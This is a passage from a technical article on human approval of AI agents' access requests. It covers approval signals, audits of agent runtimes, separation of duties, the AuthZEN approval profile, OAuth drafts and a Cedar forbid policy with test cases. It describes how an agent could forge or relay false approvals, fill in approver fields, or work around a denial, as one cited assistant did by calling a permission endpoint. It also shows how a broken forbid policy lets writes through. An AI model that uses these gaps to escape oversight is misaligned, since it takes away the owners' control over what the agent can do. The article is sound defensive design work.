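The approval must leave a record that someone other than the approver and the agent's operator can check. A field reading `approved: true` in the agent's saved state is not enough, because an auditor can't tell whether the approver, the agent or a maintenance script set it.

Kodathala and colleagues require a signature that a third party can verify with the approver's public key, which can check signatures but not create them. The signature proves that Jonas's device signed this request, but not that Jonas saw it, because the device signs the data without displaying it. To establish what he saw, an auditor also has to trust the software that generated the display.

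### Ranking the usual signals

Companies already accept many things as signs of approval, including the five below. None of these five shows whether the person who gave it had authority over the resource or was also the requester, so the system has to check both separately. The table compares them on the remaining points, starting with the weakest.

| Signal | Authenticated person | Out of the agent's reach | Exact grant | Recent, used once | Real request shown | Others can verify |
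|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's statement that someone approved | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| "Yes" in the agent's chat | Only if the chat checks identity | No | No | No | No | No |
| Field in a ticket | Depends on who can edit it | Depends on who can edit it | Rarely | No | Rarely | Only through the ticket's history |
| Click in a signed-in session | Yes, at sign-in | Only if the agent can't use the session | If the application links them | If the application enforces it | If the application builds the screen from the request | Only through the application's log |
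| Passkey signature over the request | Yes | If the agent can't reach the device | Yes | If the signed data includes a one-time number and an expiry | If trusted software builds the screen | Yes |

A "yes" in the agent's chat is better evidence of approval than the agent's own statement, because a person may have typed it. But the agent wrote the question and controls the channel that carries the answer. Mara can still reasonably use the chat to tell the agent which report she means.

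A ticket's value as proof of approval depends almost entirely on who can edit the approval field. Tickets look more official than chat messages, and many companies treat them as proof, but an agent that files tickets often has permission to update them too. The approval field is then no better evidence than the agent's own claim that someone approved. Tickets also tend to describe access in prose, and a phrase such as "billing access for Q3 cleanup" could fit several different grants.

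Vuppala considers a signed-in session sufficient for routine requests. For riskier ones, he wants something the agent can't produce, such as a passkey tap or a biometric check that confirms a live person is present. This division seems sensible if "routine" refers to the resource and the size of the grant, not to how often people ask. A click in a signed-in session could be enough to approve two hours of read access to a sales dashboard, but write access to billing should require the stronger check.

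A passkey sign-in is easily mistaken for a passkey approval, which requires the approver's device to sign the digest of each request. If Jonas uses his passkey to open the approval page in the morning and then clicks "approve" all day, he is only clicking in a signed-in session, and his device never signs the requests.

### What agent software provides by default

Developers rarely write the approval step from scratch; they use an agent runtime, a software library that carries out a model's tool calls and can pause for a person. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten of these. They tested nine, using a stand-in for the language model so that results wouldn't vary with a model's behavior, and read the released code of the tenth, OpenClaw. One of the nine, smolagents, has no built-in approval step. Two others, CrewAI and AutoGen, each have two approval mechanisms, which the researchers assessed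 separately.

| Requirement | Mechanisms measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only the approved action can run | 8 | 3 passed, 1 passed in part, 4 failed |
| Each approval works once | 7 | 2 passed, 5 passed only while the run's saved state stayed intact |
| Software limits the number of pending requests | 7 | None passed |

Three runtimes ran only the approved action: OpenAI's Agents SDK, AutoGen's approval step for running code, and the Python library for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. Google's ADK passed in part. In LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI and one of CrewAI's mechanisms, the action that ran could differ from the one the person had approved, though the researchers rated the CrewAI gap as minor. In five runtimes, the model could raise 20 approval requests in a single turn.

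The researchers read the runtimes' code and documentation and concluded that none produces an approval record that a third party could verify. Most store the approval as an unsigned flag and leave the approval screen to the developer who builds on them. Only OpenClaw shipped a screen that guards against displaying its contents misleadingly.

These results describe what a developer gets without extra work. A careful team can build a better screen, store each approval with a one-time number and let only a trusted service resume a paused run. Versions also change quickly. The audit left out Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor, three widely used proprietary products. The researchers chose criteria that match an approval system they built themselves, so another group might have weighted the requirements differently. Still, a developer shouldn't assume a runtime's pause for approval passes any of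 the seven tests until someone has checked.

### From two keys to two people

The rule that requesters may not approve their own requests is older than computers. In computing, the idea appears as "separation of privilege", one of eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder listed in 1975. They credited Roger Needham with pointing out its relevance to computers two years earlier. They argued that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different people, organizations or programs can hold the keys, and then no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only when two people give the correct command.

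David Clark and David Wilson applied the idea to business computing in a 1987 paper comparing military and commercial security. They argued that companies worry more about fraud and error than about leaked secrets, and traditionally protect themselves by dividing each transaction among several people. When a company buys goods, for example, one person authorizes the order, another records the delivery and a third approves the payment, so all three would have to cooperate to fake a purchase. The paper prompted a workshop that October, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. One of the sponsors was an institute of the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST.

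NIST now includes both ideas in SP 800-53, its general catalog of security controls. In its discussion of separation of duties, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, NIST adds that whoever administers access control should not also administer the audit function. By that rule, Jonas may approve grants but shouldn't be able to edit the log of his approvals. NIST also warns that violations can span several systems. If Mara requests access in one application and approves it in another under a different account, neither application will detect that she did both.

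Dual authorization is stricter than separation of duties. Under NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, it requires two authorized individuals to approve chosen commands or actions before they run. Mara's request and Jonas's approval satisfy separation of duties but not dual authorization, because Mara has no authority over billing. Dual authorization would require approval from Jonas and a second person with that authority, such as the head of finance.

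For changes to important system components, NIST also expects both people to have the skills to judge whether a change is correct and holds them accountable for it, according to a copy of its text in *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*. This rules out the common shortcut of having any available colleague sign second.

### When a second approver helps

Two approvers protect against one who is careless, dishonest or working from a compromised account. How much they help depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose each of them misses a bad request with probability *p*, and the second simply copies the first a fraction *c* of the time. The probability that a bad request gets past both is

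*p* × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*)

If two approvers each miss one bad request in ten and decide independently, one bad request in a hundred gets through. If the second copies the first's decision 80% of the time, 8.2 in a hundred get through, which is barely better than with one approver. The company still spends two people's time on each request, and requests take longer. Second approvers also block more good requests. If each approver wrongly refuses 5% of them and decides independently, almost 10% are refused.

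A second approver who sees that the first has agreed tends to copy that decision, so the approval page can hide it until both have answered. Choosing approvers who look for different problems also helps. Jonas knows whether the reporting agent has a legitimate reason to change invoices, while a security engineer knows what else write access to that table would let it do.

Two people who decide separately can still make the same mistake if they read the same misleading description. Adding a second approver doesn't fix a bad approval screen, so a builder with limited time should fix the screen first.

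NIST suggests rotating the duty among several people to reduce the risk of collusion. Rotation makes the requirement for skill harder to meet, since each additional person is likely to know less about billing than Jonas. Jonas alone seems enough to approve the reporting agent's two hours of access. Dual authorization makes more sense for grants that could harm the whole company or let someone change the approval system.

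### Mara owns the table herself

Suppose Mara gives the agent a task that requires access to a table she owns. She has the authority to approve that access, so her approval would prevent the agent from gaining privileges unnoticed. But she is also a requester, so nobody else would examine the grant.

Mara's approval still has value because the approval screen shows her that the agent is requesting write access, and she may decide to make the correction by hand instead. The company loses only the protection against her own errors or bad intentions.

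It can accept that loss when any harm would fall mainly on Mara's own work. For financial records or customer data, a second person with authority should approve. Small teams may have no such person. The Missouri Office of Administration's *CC Separation of Duties*, a guideline for state agencies, says that an agency where one person performs all the roles must use compensating controls, such as stronger personnel security and more auditing. For an agent's permissions, this could mean labeling the grant as self-approved, making it expire soon, and having someone outside the team review such grants every month. The approval must still happen where the agent can't control it, because Mara's ownership doesn't give the agent the right to answer for her.

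### Jonas is away

If Jonas doesn't answer, the agent doesn't get access. Some workflow software can approve a request automatically after a waiting period, but then the agent gains permissions that nobody decided to grant, for example because the approver was on vacation.

The company should name a backup approver in advance, with authority over the same table. In Vuppala's example, the assistant offers Emily a backup approver if policy provides one, and otherwise tells her that her request is waiting for approval. Neither Mara nor the agent should pick the backup when one is needed, since they could pick whoever is most likely to agree. If Jonas appoints a deputy for his absence, he should specify which resources the deputy may decide on and when the appointment ends.

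Real emergencies need a separate procedure. In its catalog, NIST advises organizations to consider the risks of dual authorization where public safety depends on an immediate response. The catalog also describes an audited override, which lets people in designated roles bypass access controls under conditions the organization has defined, such as a threat to human life or to critical operations. An incorrect billing figure due tomorrow fits neither example. Only people, not agents, should be able to use the override, and Jonas should review each use when he returns.

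### Another agent passes the approval on

When a large task involves several agents, as it often does, a coordinating agent might tell the reporting agent, "Jonas has approved write access to billing." This is an agent's statement that someone approved, the weakest signal in the ranking, and a second agent repeating it adds no evidence. The meaning can also change as the message is passed along. Jonas may have told the first agent that he was happy for someone to fix the invoice, and by the third message this has become approval of write access. The same problems arise when a person relays an approval, so Mara's report that Jonas agreed over lunch doesn't count either.

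An agent may still relay an approval if the system can verify the approval without trusting the agent. If Jonas's device signed the request, it doesn't matter how many agents handled the signature before it reached the decision point.

Developers also train models to be careful about claims of authority. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, which describe how the companies want their models to behave, both say that models should treat instructions found in documents and tool results as information, not commands. A model that applies the same caution to approvals will treat "Jonas approved this" as a report that someone should confirm.

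Such training prevents many bad requests, but it can't replace a check by the authorization system, for three reasons. First, a model usually sees only text, and a false report of approval can read exactly like a true one. Second, a model trained to be cautious can still make mistakes. If it wrongly accepted one false report in a thousand, a company whose agents received 10,000 false reports a year would have about ten unapproved grants a year. Third, the company may replace the model or connect an agent from another developer with different training.

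### Last week's "anything similar"

Suppose Jonas approved an earlier request and added that the agent could do "anything similar". This doesn't count as approval of a later request, because he hasn't seen that request and the system has already used his approval on the earlier one. The agent also shouldn't decide what counts as similar.

He may still have wanted to set a rule for future requests, and he has the authority to do so. Under the EU payment regulation, setting up such a shortcut requires its own authentication. A payer can create a list of trusted payees, and the bank may then skip the authentication steps for payments to anyone on it. But the payer has to authenticate to create the list, and again to change it. The same applies to a series of recurring payments of the same amount to the same payee.

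Kodathala and colleagues set a comparable requirement for agents. A standing approval covers only requests that match everything the person approved, except for details the approval explicitly leaves open within a stated limit. It also has a maximum number of uses and an expiry date.

Jonas could therefore approve a rule that gives the reporting agent write access to the billing table for up to two hours at a time, at most three times, until Friday. He would need to see those limits on screen and approve them as a rule. If the company's only record of approval is the phrase "anything similar" in last week's conversation, the system should refuse today's request and ask him again.

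## Getting the approval record to the policy engine

Suppose Jonas has approved two hours of write access on his phone. His decision now has to reach the decision point, and the easiest way to deliver it would be to add his name to the request's context:

```json
"context": {
  "time": "2026-11-16T14:41:00Z",
  "approver": "jonas"
}
```

A policy could then allow the write whenever `approver` matches the table's owner, but an agent could fill in the owner's name without asking anyone. A separate enforcement point doesn't solve this if it copies the name from something the agent supplied, such as a tool call argument.

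The approver's name has to come from a place the caller can't write to, or carry a signature the caller can't produce. Adding a timestamp or ticket number doesn't help, because the caller can invent those too. Once a trusted component has checked the source or signature, it can add the name to the context the policy reads. It should also delete any `approver` field that came with the request, because the policy can't check whether a name was verified.

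### A denial that can lead to a request

*AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) describes a standard way to carry an approval to the decision point. AuthZEN, the working group behind *Authorization API 1.0*, is part of the OpenID Foundation, an industry body that writes identity standards. The group adopted the profile as a working group draft in May 2026 (McGuinness, *Authorization Denied Is No Longer Enough*). Draft 1, dated June, appears to be the latest, and the details can still change.

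Under the basic API, an agent that gets a denial can stop or look for another way to get access. Nick Davis, a product vice president at the identity company Okta, says in an OpenID Foundation announcement (2026) that agents now work around policy boundaries in increasingly complex ways. Okta has a commercial interest in the problem, but Vuppala's assistant did much the same when it called the permission endpoint because a dashboard's owner was away.

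The profile gives the agent's software something legitimate to do next. The decision point can mark a denial as requestable, which means that a workflow exists for getting the missing approval. When the reporting agent first tries to write to the billing table, the decision point returns this:

```json
{
  "decision": false,
  "context": {
    "evaluation_id": "eval-301",
    "reason": "approval_required",
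    "access_request": {
      "template": "table_owner_approval",
      "expires_at": "2026-11-16T14:15:00Z"
    }
  }
}
```

- `decision` is false, so the enforcement point must block the write exactly as it would for any other denial.
- `evaluation_id` identifies this one evaluation, so that a later request can refer to it.
- `reason` is a code that software can act on.
- `access_request` marks the denial as requestable. An operation that the company forbids to agents, such as creating an approver account, would get a denial without this object.
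- `template` selects the workflow, here one that asks the table's owner.
- `expires_at` is the deadline for filing the request. It doesn't limit how long Jonas may take to answer.

The profile covers missing authority rather than missing information. If the decision point denied the write because the request omitted the agent's location, the enforcement point could add the location, but the caller has nothing already that can replace Jonas's decision.

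### From the denial to Jonas's phone

The enforcement point now files a request with the access request service, which finds an approver and tracks the answer. The service can be part of the decision point or the approval software a company already uses. The request repeats the subject, action and resource, and includes the `evaluation_id` and `expires_at` from the denial. It can also include a justification and a requested end time for the access, in this case 16:40.

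The link to the denial stops an agent from skipping the policy check and asking Jonas for something that policy forbids outright. It also stops an agent from getting a requestable denial for a test table and then filing a request for billing, because the service must reject a submission that doesn't match the denied request. The service can check the match by looking up `eval-301` in the decision point's records. If the service can't access those records, the decision point can include a `binding_token`, typically a signed copy of the denied request's details, which the enforcement point returns unchanged.

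The match always covers the subject, action and resource, but it covers other facts in the context only if the decision point has listed them as relevant in a form the caller can't alter. For example, if the billing policy treats test and production environments differently but the decision point doesn't list the environment, an agent could use a denial in one environment to request approval for the other. The list should leave out facts that always change, such as the current time, or no submission would match.

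A similar gap can affect which agent the approval covers. When an agent works for a user, the profile puts the user in `subject` and suggests a nested `act` field for the agent. The comparison with the denial skips `act` because software may move that information elsewhere in the submission. The service must separately verify any agent identity it relies on against the caller's credentials. To limit an approval to one agent, a builder should also store that agent in the approval record and check it on every use. The billing example avoids the problem by making the agent the subject. Mara's name must then go in another verified field so the service can stop her from approving a request she prompted.

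After the service accepts the submission, it returns a task handle with an identifier, a status of `pending` and an address for checking progress. The agent's software can save the handle, do other work and pick up the task days later, even from a new process. Anyone who checks the status must still authenticate, so a leaked handle alone doesn't reveal it. The task can end as `approved`, `denied`, `expired`, `cancelled` or `failed`, and the enforcement point must treat any status it doesn't recognize as not approved.

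The profile doesn't specify how Jonas learns about the request or what his screen looks like, so designing a good approval screen is still up to the builder. It does require the service to check that the approver was eligible, including under the rules on ownership and self-approval.

TYPO3's *ADR-133*, a design record from the TYPO3 content management system, shows why that check matters. The software let users with a general approval permission release agents' paused runs without checking whether those users had the rights to run the waiting tool. A non-administrator could therefore release a tool reserved for administrators, and it would run with the privileges of the run's owner. The fix applies the same access check to the approver as to the execution. That rule is a sensible minimum, but it isn't enough for privilege grants. A colleague of Jonas's who can write to the billing table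 would pass the check, yet has no authority to decide who else may write to it.

### The approval record

At 14:40 Jonas approves, and the service stores a record like this one:

```json
{
  "id": "apr-88",
  "task_id": "task-517",
  "evaluation_id": "eval-301",
  "subject":  { "type": "agent", "id": "reporting-agent" },
  "action":   { "name": "write" },
  "resource": { "type": "table", "id": "billing" },
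  "requesters": ["reporting-agent", "mara"],
  "client": "billing-gateway",
  "approver": { "type": "user", "id": "jonas" },
  "proof": "passkey-signature-4471",
  "status": "approved",
  "approved_at": "2026-11-16T14:40:00Z",
  "approved_until": "2026-11-16T16:40:00Z"
}
```

The first three fields connect the approval to the task and the original denial, so an investigator can reconstruct the sequence. The next three define what Jonas approved. `requesters` lists everyone who may not approve this request, and `client` is the enforcement point that filed it. `approver` is the authenticated person who decided, and `proof` points to the signature from his phone. The last three fields determine whether the approval is still in force. Because the profile uses fixed end times instead of durations, a late approval shortens the agent's access. If Jonas had taken until 15:40, the agent would have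 had one hour.

The profile leaves the format to the builder but lists the information the decision point must be able to get from the record. The list includes the identifiers, the subject, the approved action and resource, the requester and client, the status and the end time, but not the approver. A service could follow the profile and still give the decision point no way to identify the approver, so the builder has to add `approver` and `proof`.

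The profile also doesn't require the approver to be a person. McGuinness lists automated policy engines, risk scores and language models among the possible evaluators, and all of them produce the same `approved` status. When a rule decides a request immediately, the service can return the approval in its reply to the submission, without anyone having looked at it. This suits the automatic class of operations, where the owner has accepted a rule in advance. But a company that takes `approved` to mean that a person agreed could end up with one model approving another model's requests.

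The company therefore has to add the human-approver requirement itself. The service should set the approver's type based on how the approver authenticated, never on a label in the workflow. The authorization policy should then require a human approver for the operations that need one.

### Asking again with the approval attached

The enforcement point collects the result and sends a second request:

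```json
{
  "subject":  { "type": "agent", "id": "reporting-agent" },
  "action":   { "name": "write" },
  "resource": { "type": "table", "id": "billing" },
  "context": {
    "time": "2026-11-16T14:41:00Z",
    "approval": {
      "id": "apr-88",
      "approved_at": "2026-11-16T14:40:00Z",
      "approved_until": "2026-11-16T16:40:00Z"
    }
  }
}
```

The subject, action and resource are the same as before. The new part is `context.approval`, an object that the enforcement point must pass along exactly as the service returned it. The two times are included for the enforcement point's convenience, and the decision point shouldn't rely on them unless they match trusted data. Jonas's name doesn't appear. The decision point uses `apr-88` to find the record and takes the approver from there, so the caller can't supply the name.

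An approval is one fact in a new decision, which the decision point makes under the policies in force at that moment. People can take hours or days to answer, and in that time the company might suspend the agent, transfer the table to another owner or freeze billing data for an audit. If the approval itself granted access, the agent would get it despite those changes. Under the profile, the decision point can still deny the request, and in Cedar a forbid policy added that morning would override Jonas's approval.

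Before counting the approval in the agent's favor, the decision point must verify that the record is genuine, is still in force, and covers this agent, action and table. It must also verify that the caller presenting the record is entitled to use it. Without this check, another agent could copy `apr-88` from a log and use it. The profile states that an approval reference is not a bearer grant, meaning that holding it is not enough to use it.

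If the second request fails, the decision point can return a code and suggest what to do next:

| Code | Billing example | Suggested next step |
|---|---|---|
| `approval_expired` | The two hours are over, or Jonas withdrew his approval | File a new request |
| `out_of_scope` | The agent attached the billing approval to a payroll request | File a new request |
| `grant_pending` | Jonas approved, but another system hasn't set up the access yet | Try again later |
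| `policy_denied` | The approval is valid, but billing is frozen | Stop |
| `approval_unverifiable` | The decision point can't find or verify `apr-88` | Stop |

By default, an approval covers only the subject, action, resource and relevant context of the original denial. The service can record a wider scope, which saves repeated requests. In one of the profile's examples, the decision point denies an agent use of one tool for searching customer accounts, and the agent's owner then approves a class of customer-database tools for seven days. The submission names only the one tool, so a screen built from it would show the owner much less than the approval covers. The builder therefore has to display the scope that the service is about to record.

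`grant_pending` exists because approvals can take effect in two ways. In the billing example, the record is the grant. The enforcement point attaches it to each write for two hours, and nobody edits the table's access list. Existing approval products usually change something in another system instead, such as a group's membership, so that the ordinary rules allow the write. That change remains after the approval ends, so someone or something has to remove the agent from the group at 16:40.

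### Looking up the record or checking a signature

The decision point can verify an approval by looking up its identifier in storage it trusts. Alternatively, the service can put a signed value in the approval object's `state` field, and the decision point can check the signature without contacting the service. McGuinness allows either method or both.

| | Looking up an identifier | Checking a signed value |
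|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Storage shared with the approval service, which agents and requesters can't edit | The service's public key, synchronized clocks, and the intended recipient and end time inside the signed data |
| How it fails | An outage blocks approved work, and anyone who can edit the storage can invent approvals | A thief with the signing key can invent approvals, and a decision point that skips the recipient check may accept a value meant for another |
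| How revocation reaches it | At the next lookup, unless the decision point uses an old cached copy | Only through a separate status check or when the value expires |

The most important difference is in revocation. Suppose Jonas notices a mistake at 15:00 and withdraws his approval. With a lookup, the next write fails. A signed value that expires at 16:40 still has a valid signature, so at one write per second the agent could make another 6,000 writes. If the service issued values that lasted five minutes and renewed them while the approval stood, the agent could make about 300.

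The profile requires the decision point to check at each new evaluation whether someone has revoked or replaced the approval. A signature can't show this, so a decision point that verifies approvals entirely offline doesn't meet the requirement. A signature also can't show whether another system has already used an approval that was valid for only one grant. Signing the value reduces how much the decision point must trust the enforcement point and the network, but the company still needs a live record of which approvals are in force.

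Both methods also don't prove that Jonas approved anything. The approval service signs `state` with its own key, so the signature shows only that the service recorded an approval. Someone who takes over the service can record approvals under Jonas's name, and the decision point will accept them. The decision point or an auditor can detect these false approvals by checking the signature from Jonas's phone against a key that the service can't replace.

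For a single company, lookup seems the better default because it needs less machinery and handles revocation directly. Signed values make more sense when the decision point belongs to another organization or can't reach the storage. When a request contains both an identifier and a signed value with its own identifier, the decision point must check that the two match. Otherwise a caller could attach a valid signature to the wrong record.

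### What OAuth can and cannot supply

Many companies already control access through OAuth, a standard for giving an application a token that lets it act within limits. Three OAuth extensions handle parts of the approval problem.

Backchannel authentication (CIBA) lets an application ask an authorization server to contact a person on a separate device, such as a phone. Once the person confirms, the application collects its token. This keeps the confirmation out of the agent's reach, and the OpenID Foundation compares the AuthZEN profile to CIBA. But the token carries the authority of the person who confirmed. Mara's confirmation can't replace Jonas's, and if the agent asks Jonas, it may receive a token to act as him, which could grant far more than he meant to give. A builder can still use CIBA inside the approval service to authenticate Jonas, as long as the service keeps the token from the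 agent.

Rich authorization requests, specified in RFC 9396, replace broad labels such as "billing" with a structured description of the access an application requests. The description can identify the table and the write action, so a consent screen can show the exact access requested. However, the user is still the one who consents. *AuthZEN Request/Response Profile for OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Brossard, Gazitt and Babeanu, 2024) proposes carrying AuthZEN requests in this format, but the draft has expired.

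Token exchange, specified in RFC 8693, lets a service trade one token for another. The new token can identify Mara as the user and the reporting agent as the party acting for her. This gives the access request service the verified evidence it needs to keep Mara from approving a request made on her behalf, but it doesn't record an approval.

OAuth's specifications leave the decision to issue a token to each server's local policy. *AuthZEN Profile for OAuth 2.0 Token Issuance* (Gazitt, 2026), an individual draft from September 2026, proposes sending that decision to a policy decision point. Combined with the approval profile, this could let a server withhold a token until an approval record exists. The token would then have to expire no later than the approval, as McGuinness requires of any credential issued on the basis of an approval.

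### Two individual drafts and a Microsoft design record

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes many of the internet's technical standards and lets anyone submit a draft. An individual draft expires after six months unless its authors renew it, and the IETF doesn't endorse a draft by hosting it. Two of these drafts deal directly with people approving what agents do.

In *Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and Krishnan, 2026), the agent proposes a policy for its own task. An authorization server describes the proposal to the user, and if the user agrees, it issues a token containing a signed record of the displayed text, the click and the time. An auditor can then compare the displayed text with what the agent was allowed to do. The draft's own samples show why this comparison is needed, since the user sees an offer to add items under $50 to a shopping cart, while the agent's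 proposed policy allows any transaction of up to 50. The samples are simplified, and the final policy could be tighter.

The sample token identifies the user and the agent but has no field for a separate approver. It would suit a task on a table that Mara owns. For a task on Jonas's table, it would record Mara's consent but not the required approval from Jonas.

In *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), the approver signs the exact action with a key that the operator of the approval service doesn't hold. The signed data also includes the policy version, the agent that asked, the intended recipient and an expiry time. The agent that starts an action can't approve it. In the draft's example, a transfer of $2.4 million needs two approvers, and the signature request shown is valid for 15 minutes. Each approver's signed data includes a value unique to that attempt,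 so nobody can combine signatures from different attempts.

The design targets single irreversible actions, but a builder could treat a privilege grant as the action. The design depends mainly on the directory that links keys to people. The signature proves that the key enrolled for "jonas" signed the request, and the directory's operator vouches that this key belongs to the real Jonas.

Schrock calls the receipt evidence rather than authorization, just as the AuthZEN profile separates an approval from a decision. The July version of the draft, *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), claimed that a recipient could confirm offline that an authorized human had approved an action "exactly once". Revision 11, from August, states that offline checks can't establish whether someone has revoked the approval or used it elsewhere, and that preventing reuse requires an online store. A builder who relies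 on signed approvals for the billing table would face the same limit.

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is open source under the MIT license. One of its modules, described in Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, defines when policy checks happen and which structured context reaches the policy engine, so it is a natural place to attach an approval record. The toolkit's developers publish their design choices as numbered architecture decision records (ADRs), which guide the project but are not standards. In June 2026, the list on Microsoft's *Changelog* page ended at ADR-0025, and none of the 25 titles mentioned human approval. Anyone who plans to build on ADR 0030 should first confirm in the project's repository that the developers have accepted it, then check whether its record identifies an approver or only the user.

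Among the other mechanisms, the finished standards identify the user. Only one design always identifies a separate approver, and it is an individual draft from a single company. A builder who wants Jonas's name in the record today has to add it.

| Mechanism | Written by | Formal standing | Person identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuthZEN approval profile | McGuinness, independent | OpenID working group draft | The approver, if the builder adds one |
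| Backchannel authentication | OpenID Foundation | Published specification | The user whose authority the token carries |
| Rich authorization requests | Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell | Published IETF standards-track document | The user |
| Token exchange | Jones and four co-authors | Published IETF standards-track document | The user, along with the agent acting for them |
| Agent operation authorization | Liu and Zhu of Alibaba, Krishnan of Cisco | Individual draft, due to expire on September 17, 2026, unless renewed | The user |
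| Authorization receipts | Schrock of EMILIA Protocol, Inc. | Individual draft, expires on February 10, 2027 | The approver, through a directory |

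## Writing and testing the policy rule

Once a trusted component has fetched and verified Jonas's approval, a policy still has to check whether the approval covers the request. In Cedar, that policy has eight conditions. Without the first, an agent can write to the billing table with no approval.

### The rule in Cedar

The reporting agent's first attempt to write failed because no policy permitted it. An approval doesn't change that by itself, so the company first needs a policy that permits agents to write to tables:

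```cedar
permit (
  principal is Agent,
  action == Action::"write",
  resource is Table
);
```

This permit is deliberately broad. A second policy then blocks every write it allows, unless a suitable approval comes with the request:

```cedar
@id("agent-write-needs-approver")
forbid (
  principal is Agent,
  action == Action::"write",
  resource is Table
)
unless {
  context has approval &&                               // 1
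  context.approval.approver is User &&                  // 2
  !context.approval.requesters.contains(
      context.approval.approver) &&                     // 3
  context.approval.approver == resource.owner &&        // 4
  context.approval.agent == principal &&                // 5
  context.approval.table == resource &&                 // 6
  context.approval.permission == "write" &&             // 7
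  context.time < context.approval.until                 // 8
};
```

The annotation at the top names the policy and has no effect on the decision. The part in parentheses, called the scope, selects the requests the policy applies to, here any agent's write to any table. A request escapes the forbid only if all eight conditions hold:

1. The request carries an approval.
2. The approver is a person. This works only if the company gives agents and service accounts some entity type other than `User`.
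3. The approver isn't one of the people who prompted the request. The set contains Mara, and condition 2 already excludes the agent.
4. The approver owns the table. Cedar looks up the owner in the company's data about the table.
5. The approval is for this agent.
6. It is for this table.
7. It is for writing.
8. It hasn't expired. The trusted component must set `context.time`, because a caller who could choose the time could revive an old approval.

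The examples use short names such as `User::"jonas"` for readability. Cedar's guide to writing policies warns against this in production and recommends long random identifiers that are never reused. If Jonas left and a new employee got the same name, condition 4 would treat the new employee as the owner of the billing table.

The rule needs both a permit and a forbid. If the eight conditions were only in the permit, a colleague could bypass them by adding another permit. A forbid alone wouldn't work either. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, written for a service that checks agents' tool calls, explains that an `unless` clause on a forbid never grants anything and only specifies when the forbid doesn't apply.

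### How a forbid can drop out

When every policy evaluates to true or false, Cedar denies the request unless a permit policy applies and no forbid policy does. But a policy can also fail with an error, for example because it reads a missing field. Cedar ignores such a policy and decides the request using the others.

Cedar's documentation says its designers considered denying every request that triggers an error, but decided against it because a mistake in a 101st policy might make an application that ran well with 100 refuse everything. Cedar instead skips the broken policy, which keeps the application running, and lists the policy and its error in the diagnostics it returns with the decision.

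Skipping a broken permit is safe because it can only reduce access. Skipping a broken forbid removes a restriction. Suppose the author of the billing rule leaves out condition 1, `context has approval`, since the other conditions seem to imply it. The reporting agent then asks to write without an approval:

1. The request matches the scope of both policies.
2. The permit has no further conditions, so it evaluates to true.
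3. The forbid tries to read `context.approval.approver`, but there is no `approval`, so it fails with an error.
4. Cedar skips the forbid, finds one satisfied permit and answers Allow.

With condition 1 in place, Cedar finds that `context has approval` is false and stops before reading the missing field, because nothing after `&&` can change the result. The `unless` clause is false, so the forbid applies and Cedar returns Deny.

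The fault in the rule is hard to notice in testing because the rule still refuses bad approvals, such as an expired one or one from the wrong person. It fails when there is no approval to read, which is the case it was written for.

One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023) describes the same mistake in a network rule. One policy permitted connections to every endpoint, and another forbade connections to the administrators' endpoint unless `context.viaAdminNetwork` was true. The author expected the application to send `false` for outside connections, but the application left the field out, and Cedar allowed the connections. Cedar reported the error in its diagnostics, but the application has to read them to catch it.

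This mistake is easy to make. Cedar's guide to writing policies includes a forbid policy that blocks anyone who hasn't signed in with a second factor. The policy reads the sign-in field without checking that the field exists, though the guide does state its assumption that the field is true or false. AWS's introduction to the subject for agent developers, *Writing policies in natural language*, states the principle as "Forbid always wins", which holds only when the forbid policy evaluates without an error.

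### Catching the mistake with a schema

A schema tells Cedar which fields to expect, and its validator compares policies with the schema before anyone uses them. For the billing rule, it could look like this:

```text
entity User;
entity Agent;
entity Table { owner: User };

type Approval = {
  approver: User,
  requesters: Set<User>,
  agent: Agent,
  table: Table,
  permission: String,
  until: datetime
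};

action write appliesTo {
  principal: Agent,
  resource: Table,
  context: { time: datetime, approval?: Approval }
};
```

The question mark after `approval` makes the field optional. The validator reports an error whenever a policy reads an optional field without first checking for it with `has`, so it rejects the faulty rule and accepts the correct one. Cedar's sample code includes an exercise whose instructions, reproduced on Rust Digger, show the validator rejecting a `forbid` policy that reads an optional `owner` field without this check.

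The question mark makes `approval` optional. If the schema's author declares it as required, because every write is supposed to have one, the validator treats it as always present and accepts the faulty rule. A request without an approval then breaks the schema, but Cedar doesn't check requests against the schema by default, according to its validation guide. The forbid fails with an error, and Cedar allows the write. So the schema has to describe the requests that can arrive, including those the company wants to refuse.

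Validation is also separate from authorization. Somebody has to run it whenever a policy or the schema changes, ideally in the same automated process that deploys policies, so that the process never deploys a rule that fails validation.

### Ten test requests

Each test below changes one thing in a valid request, except the last, which changes two. In the valid request, Mara prompts the task, Jonas approves write access to billing until 16:40, and the reporting agent tries to write at 14:41. The answers come from applying Cedar's evaluation rules without checking requests against the schema.

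| Change to the valid request | Expected | Correct rule | Without condition 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| No approval | Deny | Deny | **Allow** |
| Jonas prompted the task himself | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| Another agent approved | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| A colleague who doesn't own the table approved | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| The approval is for the payroll table | Deny | Deny | Deny |
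| The approval is only for reading | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| The agent writes at 16:41 | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| The approval has no end time | Deny | **Allow** | **Allow** |
| A colleague who doesn't own the table approved, and the data about the table is missing | Deny | **Allow** | **Allow** |

Changing one thing at a time shows which condition caused the refusal. If the test had Mara approve her own request, it would still pass after someone deleted condition 3, because the request would also fail condition 4. The third test therefore has Jonas, the owner, approve his own request. The fourth test doesn't isolate condition 2, because an agent approver would also fail the ownership check.

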